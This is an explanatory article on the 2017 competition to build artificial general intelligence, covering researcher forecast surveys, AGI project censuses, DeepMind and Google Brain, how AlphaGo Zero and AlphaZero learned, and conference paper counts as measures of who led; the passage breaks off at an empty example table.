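# The competition to build artificial general intelligence in 2017: who was thought to be ahead, how that was judged, and what rivalry does to pace and safety

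## What did "general intelligence" mean in 2017, and who was trying to build it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can reason and act across a wide range of domains at about the level of a person or above. Nobody had built one in 2017, and most AI researchers were not trying to. Two well-funded laboratories were trying, DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014, and OpenAI, a San Francisco non-profit founded in December 2015. Also in 2017, the largest technology companies in the United States and China competed for researchers, chips and results in more everyday AI, and several governments drew up plans to lead in it. Talk of an "AI race" covered all of this. The word "race" fits some of it better than the rest, because it implies a shared goal, and many of the organisations with the most money had never named AGI as theirs.

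The opposite of AGI is narrow AI, which works only within a particular field or set of tasks. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) gives the example of Deep Blue, a chess computer that could beat Garry Kasparov at chess, and perhaps at multiplication, but at nothing else. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) defines AGI as a system that equals or exceeds human intelligence in a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Its idea of intelligence comes from a formal definition that Hutter published in 2007 with Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. Informally, intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This definition treats intelligence as a matter of degree and applies to both people and machines.

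As Fitzgerald and colleagues point out, an AI could be general without being very sophisticated, although most people who used the term AGI had a highly capable system in mind. Superintelligence, a term often used alongside AGI, means AI far beyond the human level. Someone who claimed in 2017 to be working on AGI might have meant a simulated brain, a computer model of human thinking or a program that would learn everything from experience.

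### How the systems of 2017 worked

Most of the progress that got people discussing AGI came from deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers (hence "deep"). Each layer performs simple arithmetic, using adjustable numbers called weights that determine how the network responds to an input. During training, a program feeds the network examples, measures how far its outputs are from the right answers, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the network can label photographs or transcribe speech without a programmer having written rules for either task.

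In reinforcement learning, a system learns without being given the right answers. It acts, receives a reward such as a game score, and adjusts itself so that actions that led to reward become more likely. In self-play, a form of reinforcement learning for contests, the system plays against a copy of itself. Its opponent therefore improves as fast as it does, and the developers need no record of human games. The method suits games with fixed rules and a clear winner, because a computer can easily play them millions of times. Few problems outside games meet these conditions. Even so, Everitt and colleagues called reinforcement learning the most promising framework then available for developing AGI, citing its successes at board games when combined with deep learning. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo was the best-known example.

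Both methods use a great deal of computing power, or compute. Training a network consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, and thousands of those multiplications can run at the same time. An ordinary processor handles only a few at once, while graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia and others had designed for drawing images, handle thousands. Google had also designed its own chip for neural networks, the tensor processing unit (TPU). Money could therefore buy faster experiments and bigger networks in a way it could not in earlier decades of AI research. Everitt and colleagues, drawing on an analysis by Amodei and Hernandez, report that the computing power available for AI had been doubling every three to four months.

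At the end of the year, Axios' *The biggest AI stories of 2017* collected picks from people in the field. Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, chose the victory of his university's program Libratus over four top professionals at no-limit Texas Hold 'em, a form of poker in which players may bluff. A researcher at Baidu, the Chinese search company, picked a Stanford system that detected irregular heartbeats. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, thought the year had brought no single breakthrough as spectacular as AlphaGo's in 2016. His list of three advances included AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program, which quickly learned to play chess well beyond the level of the best existing engines. Another was machine translation built on "attention", a way for a network to weigh the relevance of each word in a text to every other. This design, the transformer,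 became the basis of later language models.

None of these systems could do another's task. Libratus, for example, could not translate. AlphaZero came closest to generality because one learning procedure mastered several board games, and Everitt and colleagues saw it as a sign of a trend in that direction. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the procedure had learned only board games.

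### When researchers expected machines to catch up

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of researchers who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. Of the 1,634 researchers contacted, 352 (21%) replied. They replied in May and June 2016, so the results record opinion a year before the paper appeared.

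The central question concerned "high-level machine intelligence", which Grace and colleagues defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is a harder standard than AGI as defined above, since a machine that matched people at most things, or beat them at greater expense, would fail it. Each respondent supplied three points of a forecast, either the years by which the chance would reach given levels or the chance by given years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 10% after nine years and 50% after 45 years, which gives a median date of 2061. (When they compare their result with another survey they use 2057.)

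Respondents disagreed widely about that date. Those who had taken their first degree in Asia put the 50% point 30 years away, and those from North America 74. Seniority and citation counts did not predict their forecasts. The wording of the question mattered even more. When Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to carry out every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, the forecast was 122 years. A machine that can do every task can do every job, so the date for jobs should come no later than the date for tasks, but it came 77 years later. Researchers evidently had no settled idea of what they were forecasting, and 2061 is better read as a sign that the profession thought it was far off than as an estimate of when it would happen.

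Forecasts for nearer milestones varied less. On average, the respondents expected AI to outperform people at translating languages by 2024, writing high-school essays by 2026, driving trucks by 2027 and performing surgery by 2053. Their median estimate was only a 10% chance that machines would become vastly better than people at everything within two years of reaching the high-level standard. This matters to the case for racing, because the belief that the first to build AGI would win everything usually depends on such a sudden acceleration.

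Katja Grace has since led three more rounds, in 2022, 2023 and 2024, as she recounts in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. (AI Impacts is the research group behind the series.) The questions of 2022 were almost identical to those of 2016, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022); a follow-up that Zhang and colleagues ran in 2019 used altered definitions and does not belong in the series. The results of the latest round came out only in September 2026, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, sets out the sequence:

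| Round | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2042 |

Over eight years of surveys, AI researchers' expected wait for machines that could do all tasks fell from 45 years to 18. The estimate barely changed in the first six years, then dropped sharply between the summer of 2022 and 2023, the period in which ChatGPT was released. That drop could partly reflect a different sample, since the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), reached 2,778 researchers through six publication venues, while the earlier rounds had used two. The surveys also still showed an odd gap between tasks and occupations. In the 2024 round, the date for automating all occupations was 2098, 56 years after the date for all tasks.

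The newest figure also has weaknesses. Only about 10% of those invited replied, and the 1,580 respondents probably include too few researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to. The answers were more than 18 months old when they were published. The respondents may also have predicted dates that are too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had underestimated it, though they did better than the general public.

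### Who was trying to build it

*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017), published in November 2017, was the first attempt to list every active AGI project to inform policy. Seth Baum directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank. He worked entirely from open sources. According to the institute's summary of the survey, he used 11 earlier technical surveys, eight years of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, seven years of proceedings from the AGI conferences, two online lists, keyword searches and his own knowledge of the field.

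In their update, Fitzgerald and colleagues included a project if it identified itself as AGI work or was trying to build something that people regard as AGI, human-level intelligence or superintelligence. They excluded groups that worked only on deep learning and related techniques, unless those groups explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. They explain that deep learning had grown too large to survey project by project and would have swamped everything else. The resulting list therefore records who declared an intention to build AGI, without measuring who had the means to do it.

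Baum found 45 projects with a presence in 30 countries. He treated the number as a lower bound, since he would have missed any project that published nothing. Most were based in the United States, and nearly all the others were in countries allied with it. The only projects wholly outside that group were in China or Russia, and these had strong academic or Western ties. All six Chinese projects were small, although some belonged to organisations that could have expanded them quickly.

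The three largest projects were DeepMind, OpenAI and the Human Brain Project, a European academic consortium headquartered in Lausanne that was trying to simulate the brain. Most of the others were small or medium-sized. Fitzgerald and colleagues re-sorted Baum's 45 projects by their own slightly revised rules and put 25 of them in the two smallest classes, which run up to about 15 full-time staff.

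Universities housed 20 of the 45 projects, wholly or in part, while private companies housed 11 and listed companies six. The academic projects tended to describe their goal as advancing knowledge, and the corporate ones as benefiting humanity. Only one project stated profit as a goal, though companies ran more than a third of them. Baum cautioned that stated goals might not be the real ones, and that caution seems justified about profit.

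In the re-sorted figures, 13 projects were actively working on safety, four acknowledged the issue but had no dedicated work on it, two dismissed it, and 26 had no stated position that the researchers could find. Corporate projects were more likely than academic ones to be doing safety work. Most of the projects openly trying to build AGI had apparently published nothing about keeping it under control, though they may have been working on it privately.

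Fitzgerald and colleagues counted only ten AGI projects with military links in 2017 (they name nine). Most were American university groups that received research money from bodies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. They found no public evidence that any military was pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes, but noted that a serious programme of that kind might well be secret.

### What changed by 2020, and what only seemed to

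Three years later the count stood at 72 projects in 37 countries. That was 60% more projects than Baum had found, but most of the increase came from better searching. Besides using Baum's methods, Fitzgerald and colleagues searched Crunchbase, which lists start-ups, and GitHub, where programmers share code, and took suggestions from readers. They found 26 of the 39 projects new to the list through these added sources. Twenty-four of the 39 had already been running in 2017, as had one other project that had since lapsed, so the corrected total for 2017 is 70. Between 2017 and 2020, 13 of the 70 stopped and 15 others started.

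The table gives their figures, all sorted by the 2020 rules. The first two columns differ because of searching, and the last two because time passed.

| | Baum's 2017 list | Active in 2017, corrected | Active in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| Countries with a presence | 30 | 36 | 37 |
| In academic institutions | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| In private companies | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| Stating humanitarian goals | 19 | 33 | 38 |
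| Active on safety | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| With military links | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Smallest size class | 13 | 28 | 30 |
| Largest size class | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The great majority of the projects Baum missed were small private companies, some of them one person's hobby. He seems to have found every large project and all but one of the medium-sized ones, so the correction changes very little about who might have reached AGI. The table has a fourth large project because the revised size classes also count Blue Brain, another brain simulation in Lausanne, as large.

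### The rich organisations that were aiming elsewhere

Several of the world's wealthiest technology companies are not on the list. Fitzgerald and colleagues searched with particular care for AGI projects at Alibaba, Amazon, Apple, Intel, Salesforce, Sony and Twitter, and found none. That search dates from 2020, but none of the 13 projects that had lapsed since 2017 belonged to these companies either. The 2020 list includes AGI groups at Facebook, Baidu, Tencent and Uber, all in the medium class (roughly 15 to 30 people) or below. Microsoft's group ranked one class above medium, and DeepMind was the only project inside a large technology company to reach the top class.

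Fitzgerald and colleagues counted Google's DeepMind as an AGI project but not Google Brain, the company's other main AI laboratory, because they judged that it focused on narrow AI. Yet several of the researchers who designed the transformer in 2017 worked at Google Brain, and they were trying to improve translation. Organisations that never mentioned AGI were producing some of the parts for it, which a survey of stated aims could not show. These organisations could also have changed their stated aim far more quickly than a small AGI start-up could have acquired their chips and staff.

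Governments were mostly not trying to build general intelligence either. Fitzgerald and colleagues read China's 2017 national AI plan, and Vladimir Putin's remarks on AI that year, as referring mainly to narrow AI. The European Commission was a partial exception, because it funded the Human Brain Project in the hope of reviving the European economy.

They also noticed that DeepMind and OpenAI, the two projects most easily cast as rivals, collaborated on safety research, and that many smaller projects shared staff or parent organisations. They took this as a sign that the community was at least partly cooperative. This is fair evidence of how the field presented itself in public, but only weak evidence of what the organisations' leaders thought of one another.

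### Whether there was anything to aim at

Some prominent researchers thought AGI was a poor name for a goal, or not a goal at all. Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI research, objected to the word "general" because he thought human intelligence was highly specialised, so a machine that matched it would not be general in any strict sense. He expected machines to match people one day, but in 2017 he thought they were not yet close to the general intelligence of a rat, because they could not learn how the world works by observing it, as young animals do.

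Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and the founder of Rethink Robotics, criticized the habit of inferring general ability from narrow success. In a September 2017 essay, he argued that when a person does one thing very well, others can reasonably guess what else that person can do, but that people make the same guess about machines and get it wrong. He thought research under the AGI label was stuck on problems of reasoning and common sense that were already fifty years old. When Axios asked him for the year's most important AI story, he chose a television advertisement in which the National Football League boasted of its machine learning, because it showed how far the hype had spread.

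The 77-year gap in the Grace survey partly supports these critics, since forecasts for a well-defined goal should not shift by most of a century when the question changes from tasks to jobs. But a vague goal can still direct money and people, and DeepMind and OpenAI had grown into two of the three largest projects on Baum's list while pursuing general intelligence.

People disagreed about whether a race to AGI would have a finishing line. The researcher Eric Drexler, whose view Everitt and colleagues report, argued that AI tools might take over AI development bit by bit until the whole process exceeded human ability, without anyone building a single system that plans and pursues its own goals. There would then be no particular day on which someone crossed the line. Everitt and colleagues also report the opposing worry of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Gwern that competing organisations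 would find turning such tools into general agents too useful to resist. Nine years on, researchers still disagree about where the line would be. In a small poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% answered that AGI already existed, while 52.4% thought that reaching it would take a fundamental discovery.

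## Which firms were thought best placed, and why?

Three published assessments from 2016 and 2017 put Google or its subsidiary DeepMind ahead, but they were on different questions, and only one was about AGI.

In October 2016, a reporter asked Nick Bostrom, who was then running the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, who was leading the global AI race. He immediately named DeepMind, according to Business Insider's *Google DeepMind is winning the race to develop human-level artificial intelligence*, because he thought it was the biggest group working specifically on general intelligence. He added that Facebook, Baidu and OpenAI also had efforts under way, but he chose DeepMind again when journalists later asked him to pick "one horse". He did not claim that DeepMind's methods were closer to working than anyone else's, and said it was not yet clear which approach would succeed.

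In *Who are the 7 Standout Companies Forging the Future of Artificial Intelligence?*, Jang (2017), a research engineer at Google Brain, ranked companies by their lead in AI research, not by how close they were to AGI. He put DeepMind first, Google, Facebook and OpenAI joint second, Baidu and Microsoft joint third, Apple fourth and IBM tenth, with nobody in between. (A news site carried the ranking in July 2017, but he may have written it some months earlier.) He credited DeepMind with highly respected papers on many topics, a varied staff and unmatched publicity. He almost ranked OpenAI first for the quality of its researchers, but he thought it was too new and had produced nothing comparable to AlphaGo. Jang declared his bias at the outset, and two of his top four were Alphabet companies. He also wrote that no technology firm led AI research "by a substantial margin".

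The third verdict, The Economist's *Google leads in the race to dominate artificial intelligence* (2017), appeared on 7 December and was mostly about business. The full text, reproduced in VRROOM's *Google Leads In The Race To Dominate AI*, covers advertising, cloud services, voice assistants and self-driving cars. It gives Google the lead on talent, computing power and data. It mentions general intelligence only near the end, as something probably decades away, but quotes Jeff Dean, the head of Google Brain, as saying of cracking general AI, "We absolutely want to". Fitzgerald and colleagues classed Google Brain as narrow AI, but Dean's ambitions evidently went further.

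Bostrom and Jang both gave their opinions before DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 and AlphaZero in December. The reputation they reported came largely from the original AlphaGo and from earlier programs that had learned to play Atari games. These later results gave people a better reason to connect DeepMind's successes at games with general intelligence.

### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

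Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. It has so many possible positions that a computer cannot play well by calculating far ahead, which is how chess programs had beaten people. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. In January 2017 a stronger version called Master won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals. In May, as Scientific American recounts, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top player. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) identifies Master as the version that played him. Professionals had already seen AlphaGo's lead in the online games, so the match mainly confirmed it in public.

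The version that beat Lee learned first by imitating 100,000 games by strong amateurs and then by playing against itself, according to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* (2017). It used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge who was winning.

AlphaGo Zero had no human games to imitate and started by placing stones at random. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe its single network, which takes the position of the stones and the recent history of the game as input and produces two outputs. The first, *p*, gives a probability for each possible move. The second, *v*, estimates who will win, on a scale from −1 (a certain loss for the player about to move) to +1 (a certain win).

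The program chooses a move by Monte Carlo tree search rather than simply playing the one with the highest probability. It first runs 1,600 simulations, each of which follows a line of possible moves from the current position. At every step, the simulation takes the move with the highest value of *Q* + *U*. *Q* is the average result that earlier simulations found after that move. *U* is proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*), where *P* is the probability the network gave the move and *N* is the number of times the search has already tried it. The search therefore soon tries the moves that the network favours, but *U* shrinks with each visit, so it keeps returning to a move only if the results are good. When a simulation reaches a position that the search has not yet examined, the network evaluates it, and the program uses that value to update *Q* for all the moves that led there.

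At the end of the search, the program converts the number of visits to each move into a new list of probabilities, π, and chooses its move from that list. Because π includes the benefit of looking ahead, it is usually better than the network's first guess, *p*. When the game is over, the program also knows the true result, *z*, which is +1 or −1. Training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to make this quantity as small as possible:

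loss = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network's prediction of the winner was far off. The second, summed over all the moves, is large when the network's move probabilities differ from those produced by the search. The third discourages very large weights, which tend to make a network fit its training examples too closely. The improved network then guides the next searches, which produce better games to learn from. Jang, who wrote the 2017 ranking, has since explained the advantage of this in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Building AlphaGo from scratch*. Simple reinforcement learning requires working out which of many actions earned the reward, whereas AlphaGo's search supplies a better target for every move.

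After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version 100–0. Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for 40 days, and it beat Master by 89 games to 11.

| Version | Notable opponent | Human games in training | Chips used to play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Fan Hui, European champion, 2015 | Yes | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
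| AlphaGo Lee | Lee Sedol, March 2016 | Yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Ke Jie, May 2017 | Yes | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | AlphaGo Master | No | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

AlphaZero applied almost the same method as AlphaGo Zero to Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) removed several features that suited only Go. AlphaGo Zero had used the fact that a Go position stays equivalent when the board is rotated or reflected, which is untrue of chess. It was also designed for games that always end in a win or a loss, so the researchers had to allow for draws. They used essentially the same settings for all three games.

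In chess, AlphaZero surpassed Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games and drew 72. Against Elmo, the leading shogi program, it won 90 games, lost eight and drew two. At Go, it won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. Silver and colleagues did not test it against the stronger version trained for 40 days.

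### Why learning without human games seemed to matter

Most machine learning in 2017 relied on examples people had supplied. Silver and colleagues argued that expert examples are often expensive or unreliable, and that even good ones may limit a system to the level of the experts it copies. Satinder Singh, a University of Michigan computer scientist who was not involved in the work, similarly told Quanta Magazine that a system that learns to imitate people can do no more than that. In many fields, expert examples do not exist. A program that could learn without them might make progress where human expertise was lacking, and DeepMind suggested protein folding, energy use and the search for new materials as applications.

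An experiment in the AlphaGo Zero paper supports him. The researchers trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. This network predicted them better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught network was beating it within the first day of training, so playing well was evidently different from imitating experts accurately.

Master used AlphaGo Zero's algorithm and network design but still learned from human games, and it finished only 327 rating points behind AlphaGo Zero. It was 1,119 points ahead of AlphaGo Lee, which had also learned from human games, so most of the progress after the Lee match came from better algorithms and networks. AlphaGo Zero showed that a program could reach the top level without human games, which mattered for generality, but it did not show that those games had been holding AlphaGo back very much.

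AlphaZero was stronger evidence of generality, because earlier chess programs had relied on decades of hand-tuned chess knowledge. But only its learning procedure was general. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network that has learned shogi cannot play Go well. AlphaZero did not use what it had learned on one task to do another. Hassabis called this ability, known as transfer learning, "the key to general intelligence", according to Turck (2018) in *Frontier AI*.

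### Why Go might be a poor guide

Self-play requires fixed rules and a clear winner, and AlphaGo Zero's method also needs a game in which both players can see the whole board. Its tree search can look ahead only if the program knows exactly which position will follow each move, and its network can learn to predict the winner only if each game has one. Without the search, AlphaGo Zero's rating dropped from 5,185 to 3,055, slightly below the version that had beaten the European champion in 2015. Much of its superhuman play therefore depended on a perfect simulator of the game, which people don't have when they negotiate a contract or run a hospital.

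David Silver, who led DeepMind's AlphaGo team, acknowledged part of the problem, telling Nature (2017) that wider use in the real world would require learning from less data and experience. Another step would be for the program to learn the rules of a game for itself. DeepMind later achieved this with MuZero, which learned its own model of how its moves would affect a game, although it still played games with scores.

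The need for a score may have been the harder limitation. In *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 magazine investigation, Hodson observed that few problems outside games provide a single number that measures progress. He gave the example of DeepMind's program for Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy blocks. The program found a clever way to get the ball behind the blocks, but would have failed if someone had moved the paddle slightly higher. Current and former researchers at DeepMind and Google told Hodson anonymously that they doubted this approach could reach AGI.

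In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, said it was an overstatement to claim that the programs had started from nothing. He wanted AI researchers to pay more attention to what a system should have built in. The AlphaZero paper gives him some support, since Silver and colleagues say Go suits their type of network unusually well because its rules are the same everywhere on the board. They say chess and shogi suit it less, but AlphaZero mastered those too. This suggests that the method is not specific to Go, though all three are board games.

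Turck reports that other researchers dismissed AlphaZero as brute force. Its training did take a lot of computing power, with 5,000 of Google's TPUs generating games and 64 newer ones adjusting the network. But when playing chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

### DeepMind and Google Brain

People who called Google the leader were counting two laboratories together, though these had different aims and were run separately. Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with the mission to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. Google bought it for about $500m according to The Economist, or $600m according to Hodson, but it remained a separate company with its own research programme.

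Google Brain began as an internal project in 2011. Andrew Ng, a Stanford academic who helped to start it, told BNN's *'Better than humans'* (2017) that he had wanted somebody with enough computers to build very large neural networks. Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, admitted that he had ignored the project at first. By 2017 Google was putting machine learning into nearly all its products, and Brain worked closely with the product teams.

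People disagreed about how much of Brain's work was basic research. Facebook's Yann LeCun had written that much of it concentrated on applications, and Turck, an investor with no connection to Brain or DeepMind, also described Brain as the more applied of the two. Jang called LeCun's claim "categorically false". He had job offers from both laboratories and chose Brain because he thought it would give him more freedom to design his own projects. His choice suggests that an ambitious researcher could do long-term work without joining DeepMind.

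Business Insider counted about 250 DeepMind staff at King's Cross in October 2016, while Turck gave a figure of 700 in April 2018. *Probably the smartest brain in Britain* (Whipple, 2018) also gave 700 that December, 400 of them with doctorates. The figure for 2017 must lie between these, but some of the apparent growth may come from counting offices outside London. Hodson reports that DeepMind spent £200m on staff in 2017, billed other Alphabet companies £54m and lost £282m.

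Google paid for all this without having complete control, at least on paper. A person familiar with the sale told Hodson that, before it went through, the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of any AGI that DeepMind built. A different source said that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement. According to Trusted Reviews' *What is Google DeepMind?*, DeepMind had also insisted that nobody use its work for military or intelligence purposes. If Hodson's source was right, Google could have owned the first company to build AGI without having the right to decide what happened to that AGI.

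It is unclear how much the contract would have mattered in practice. Google was DeepMind's only shareholder and covered its losses. In November 2018 Google announced that it would absorb DeepMind's health division, although Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google's accounts, products or services. The episode showed that Google could reorganise at least part of DeepMind when it wanted to, although AGI was not involved.

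In return, DeepMind got computing power that few others could have supplied. The 5,000 TPUs behind AlphaZero give an idea of how much self-play required. Some press coverage obscured this. Scientific American wrote that AlphaGo Zero's training "involved four TPUs", but those were the ones it used to play its matches. Jang thought plentiful computing power affected even the ideas that researchers came up with, and that lacking it handicapped OpenAI.

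Google's data was a different kind of advantage. Search, YouTube, Gmail and Google Photos provided huge numbers of examples for systems that ranked results, suggested replies or recognised faces. This data was a good reason for The Economist to put Google first in commercial AI, but it had little to do with DeepMind's most famous results of 2017, because AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero generated their own.

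### Facebook, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and IBM

The other large Western firms differed in how much freedom they gave their researchers. The Economist described Microsoft and IBM as investing heavily in research without requiring scientists to apply it to products. Apple and Amazon expected all research to feed into products and said little about their work, while Google and Facebook fell in between. The sizes of their AI efforts are hard to compare because the work was spread through each company, and The Economist found it difficult even to separate their AI investments from the rest.

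Facebook's standing was closest to Google's. LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, led its laboratory, Facebook AI Research (FAIR), and a separate group under Joaquin Candela applied machine learning to the company's products. Jang associated FAIR with computer vision and language problems such as answering questions. Facebook was also strong in engineering. In 2017 it trained a network on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, in one hour with 256 GPUs, while the winners of the 2012 ImageNet contest had needed five or six days with two. Jang's criticisms were that FAIR rarely gave research posts to people without doctorates and that Google's free software for building neural networks, TensorFlow, had almost driven out Facebook's. He ranked FAIR second partly on its very good reputation, and admitted that he knew little else about it.

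Microsoft had the longest research tradition of the software companies, and had published more AI conference papers since 2000 than any other firm in The Economist's chart (Garcìa Veiga, 2018, *Battle of the brains*, a summary of the article). In January 2017 it bought Maluuba, a Canadian start-up that was teaching machines to read and write, and later that year it set up a research group, MSR AI, to work on more general AI. Jang attributed Microsoft's lower rank to its hiring of experienced professors when doctoral students were driving the deep learning revolution, so the company "sort of missed out". Its neural-network software had also attracted less interest than its competitors'.

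Amazon was much stronger in using AI than in publishing research on it. It had about 80,000 robots in its warehouses, and automated recommendations accounted for more than a third of what people bought from it. It was also one of the three largest sellers of cloud computing, and offered machine learning to other businesses through its cloud. Jang had heard good things about Amazon's researchers but did not know enough to rank them, which was predictable given the company's secrecy and is little evidence of how good they were. The Economist named Amazon and Google as the firms that had gone furthest in applying AI across their operations.

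Apple was early to voice assistants, buying Siri in 2010, and an investor told BNN that it had bought at least eight AI start-ups in the three years to October 2017. But it struggled to recruit researchers. Researchers build careers on published work, and LeCun told The Economist that scientists would refuse a job they could not discuss because "you'll be killing their career". Jang also cited recruitment in ranking Apple fourth, saying that a company organised around finished products had trouble attracting people who wanted to solve general AI.

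IBM had the best-known name in AI among the general public, after Deep Blue's chess victory in 1997 and years of advertising for Watson, its AI platform for businesses, in which it had invested more than $15bn. The Economist found AI researchers dismissive of the company, and critics told it that IBM lacked unique data. Jang thought much of Watson made little use of modern methods. He also repeated a former employee's description of the work as a "total disaster" under managers who did not understand machine learning, though that is one person's account at second hand. The Economist still expected IBM to find customers, because executives at other companies felt they needed an AI strategy and would pay to get one quickly.

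## How did people measure who was ahead?

Nobody could measure progress towards AGI directly in 2017, so people used research papers, chips, salaries, takeovers and patents as proxies. Google led clearly in papers and chips, but by very different margins. It published about three times as many papers as the leading universities, according to one count, and one of its laboratories had 167 times as many chips as OpenAI, according to an estimate of computing power.

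Several of these figures come from private emails. Elon Musk, who co-chaired OpenAI until February 2018, later sued the organisation and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Much of their correspondence became public through the court case and OpenAI's replies to it.

### Papers

Machine-learning researchers publish mostly at conferences, and each paper lists its authors' employers, so anyone with the list of papers can rank institutions. Andrej Karpathy, who left OpenAI in 2017 to run AI at Tesla, did this for ICML 2017. *Stats on ICML 2017 accepted papers* (2017), a short program posted anonymously that May, shows the choices involved. It ranks institutions by first author, last author or all authors. It merges different names for the same employer, counting "Google Brain" and "Google Research" as Google, but keeps DeepMind separate.

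Whether DeepMind was counted separately from Google could change who came first. In Paper Copilot's *NIPS 2017 Venue Overview*, Carnegie Mellon University leads with 113 authors, followed by DeepMind with 95, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with 92 and Google with 85. Together, the two Alphabet laboratories have 180 and lead easily. Greydanus (2017), a researcher who attended the conference, combined them and counted 210 for Google and 108 for Carnegie Mellon. The choice mattered less at ICML, where Paper Copilot's *ICML 2017 Venue Overview* has both Google and DeepMind ahead of every university.

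These appear to be counts of authorships rather than people or papers. Greydanus notes that he counted anyone with several papers several times. According to NIPS's *opening remarks*, the roughly 10,000 names on that year's submissions belonged to 7,844 people. Counting authorships also gives more credit for papers with many authors. Leiphone, a Chinese technology news site, found 42 papers with Google authors at ICML 2017, at least one of them from a workshop, and 17 DeepMind papers presented as talks. Google and DeepMind were almost level in authorships there, but on these figures Google had more than twice as many papers.

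*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes the best-known of these rankings, a chart that Karpathy emailed to Musk on 31 January 2018. It showed how many papers each institution had submitted to ICLR 2018, a deep learning conference. Google had 83, while Berkeley, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and MIT had between 20 and 30 each. Karpathy called the chart imperfect because not every company prioritised publishing, but he thought it indicative. Within the hour, Musk forwarded the email to OpenAI's leaders and told them OpenAI was heading for "certain failure" relative to Google.

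The totals in the chart included papers that ICLR had turned down. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2018 Venue Overview* lists 496 rejections and 337 acceptances that year, so a laboratory could have raised its total by sending in weak papers. *An early overview of ICLR2018 (part 3)*, by the blogger prlz77, lists Google researchers on 121 submissions, 38 more than Karpathy's chart. The blogger and Karpathy may have matched researchers to employers differently. The blogger's ranking of organisations includes "socher.org", the personal email domain of the researcher Richard Socher, so any paper on which he gave that address did not count towards his employer's total.

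| Conference | Count by | Unit | Google | DeepMind | Leading university |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2017 | Paper Copilot | Authorships | 104 | 99 | 76 |
| NIPS 2017 | Paper Copilot | Authorships | 85 | 95 | 113 |
| NIPS 2017 | Greydanus | Authorships | 210 (with DeepMind) | in Google's total | 108 |
| ICLR 2018 | Chart sent by Karpathy | Submissions | 83 | not stated | 20–30 |
| ICLR 2018 | prlz77 | Submissions | 121 | not stated | not stated |

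Google did lead in the table, but Karpathy exaggerated its lead. In a second email that day, he told Musk that Google owned "about a third of all research". ICLR received 935 submissions by the blogger's figures, so Google's share was 9% using the 83 papers in Karpathy's chart and 13% using the higher count. Even if ICLR had accepted all 83, they would have made up only a quarter of the accepted papers.

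A large company can also lead in total papers just by having more researchers. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, made a similar point in his reply to Musk that evening. "We don't encourage paper writing", he wrote, so OpenAI did not try to maximise acceptances. He expected OpenAI to have the most accepted papers in the field per person submitting, though he gave no figures.

The example below uses invented numbers for three laboratories to show how much depends on the choice of ratio.

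| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B | Laboratory C |
|---|---|---|---|
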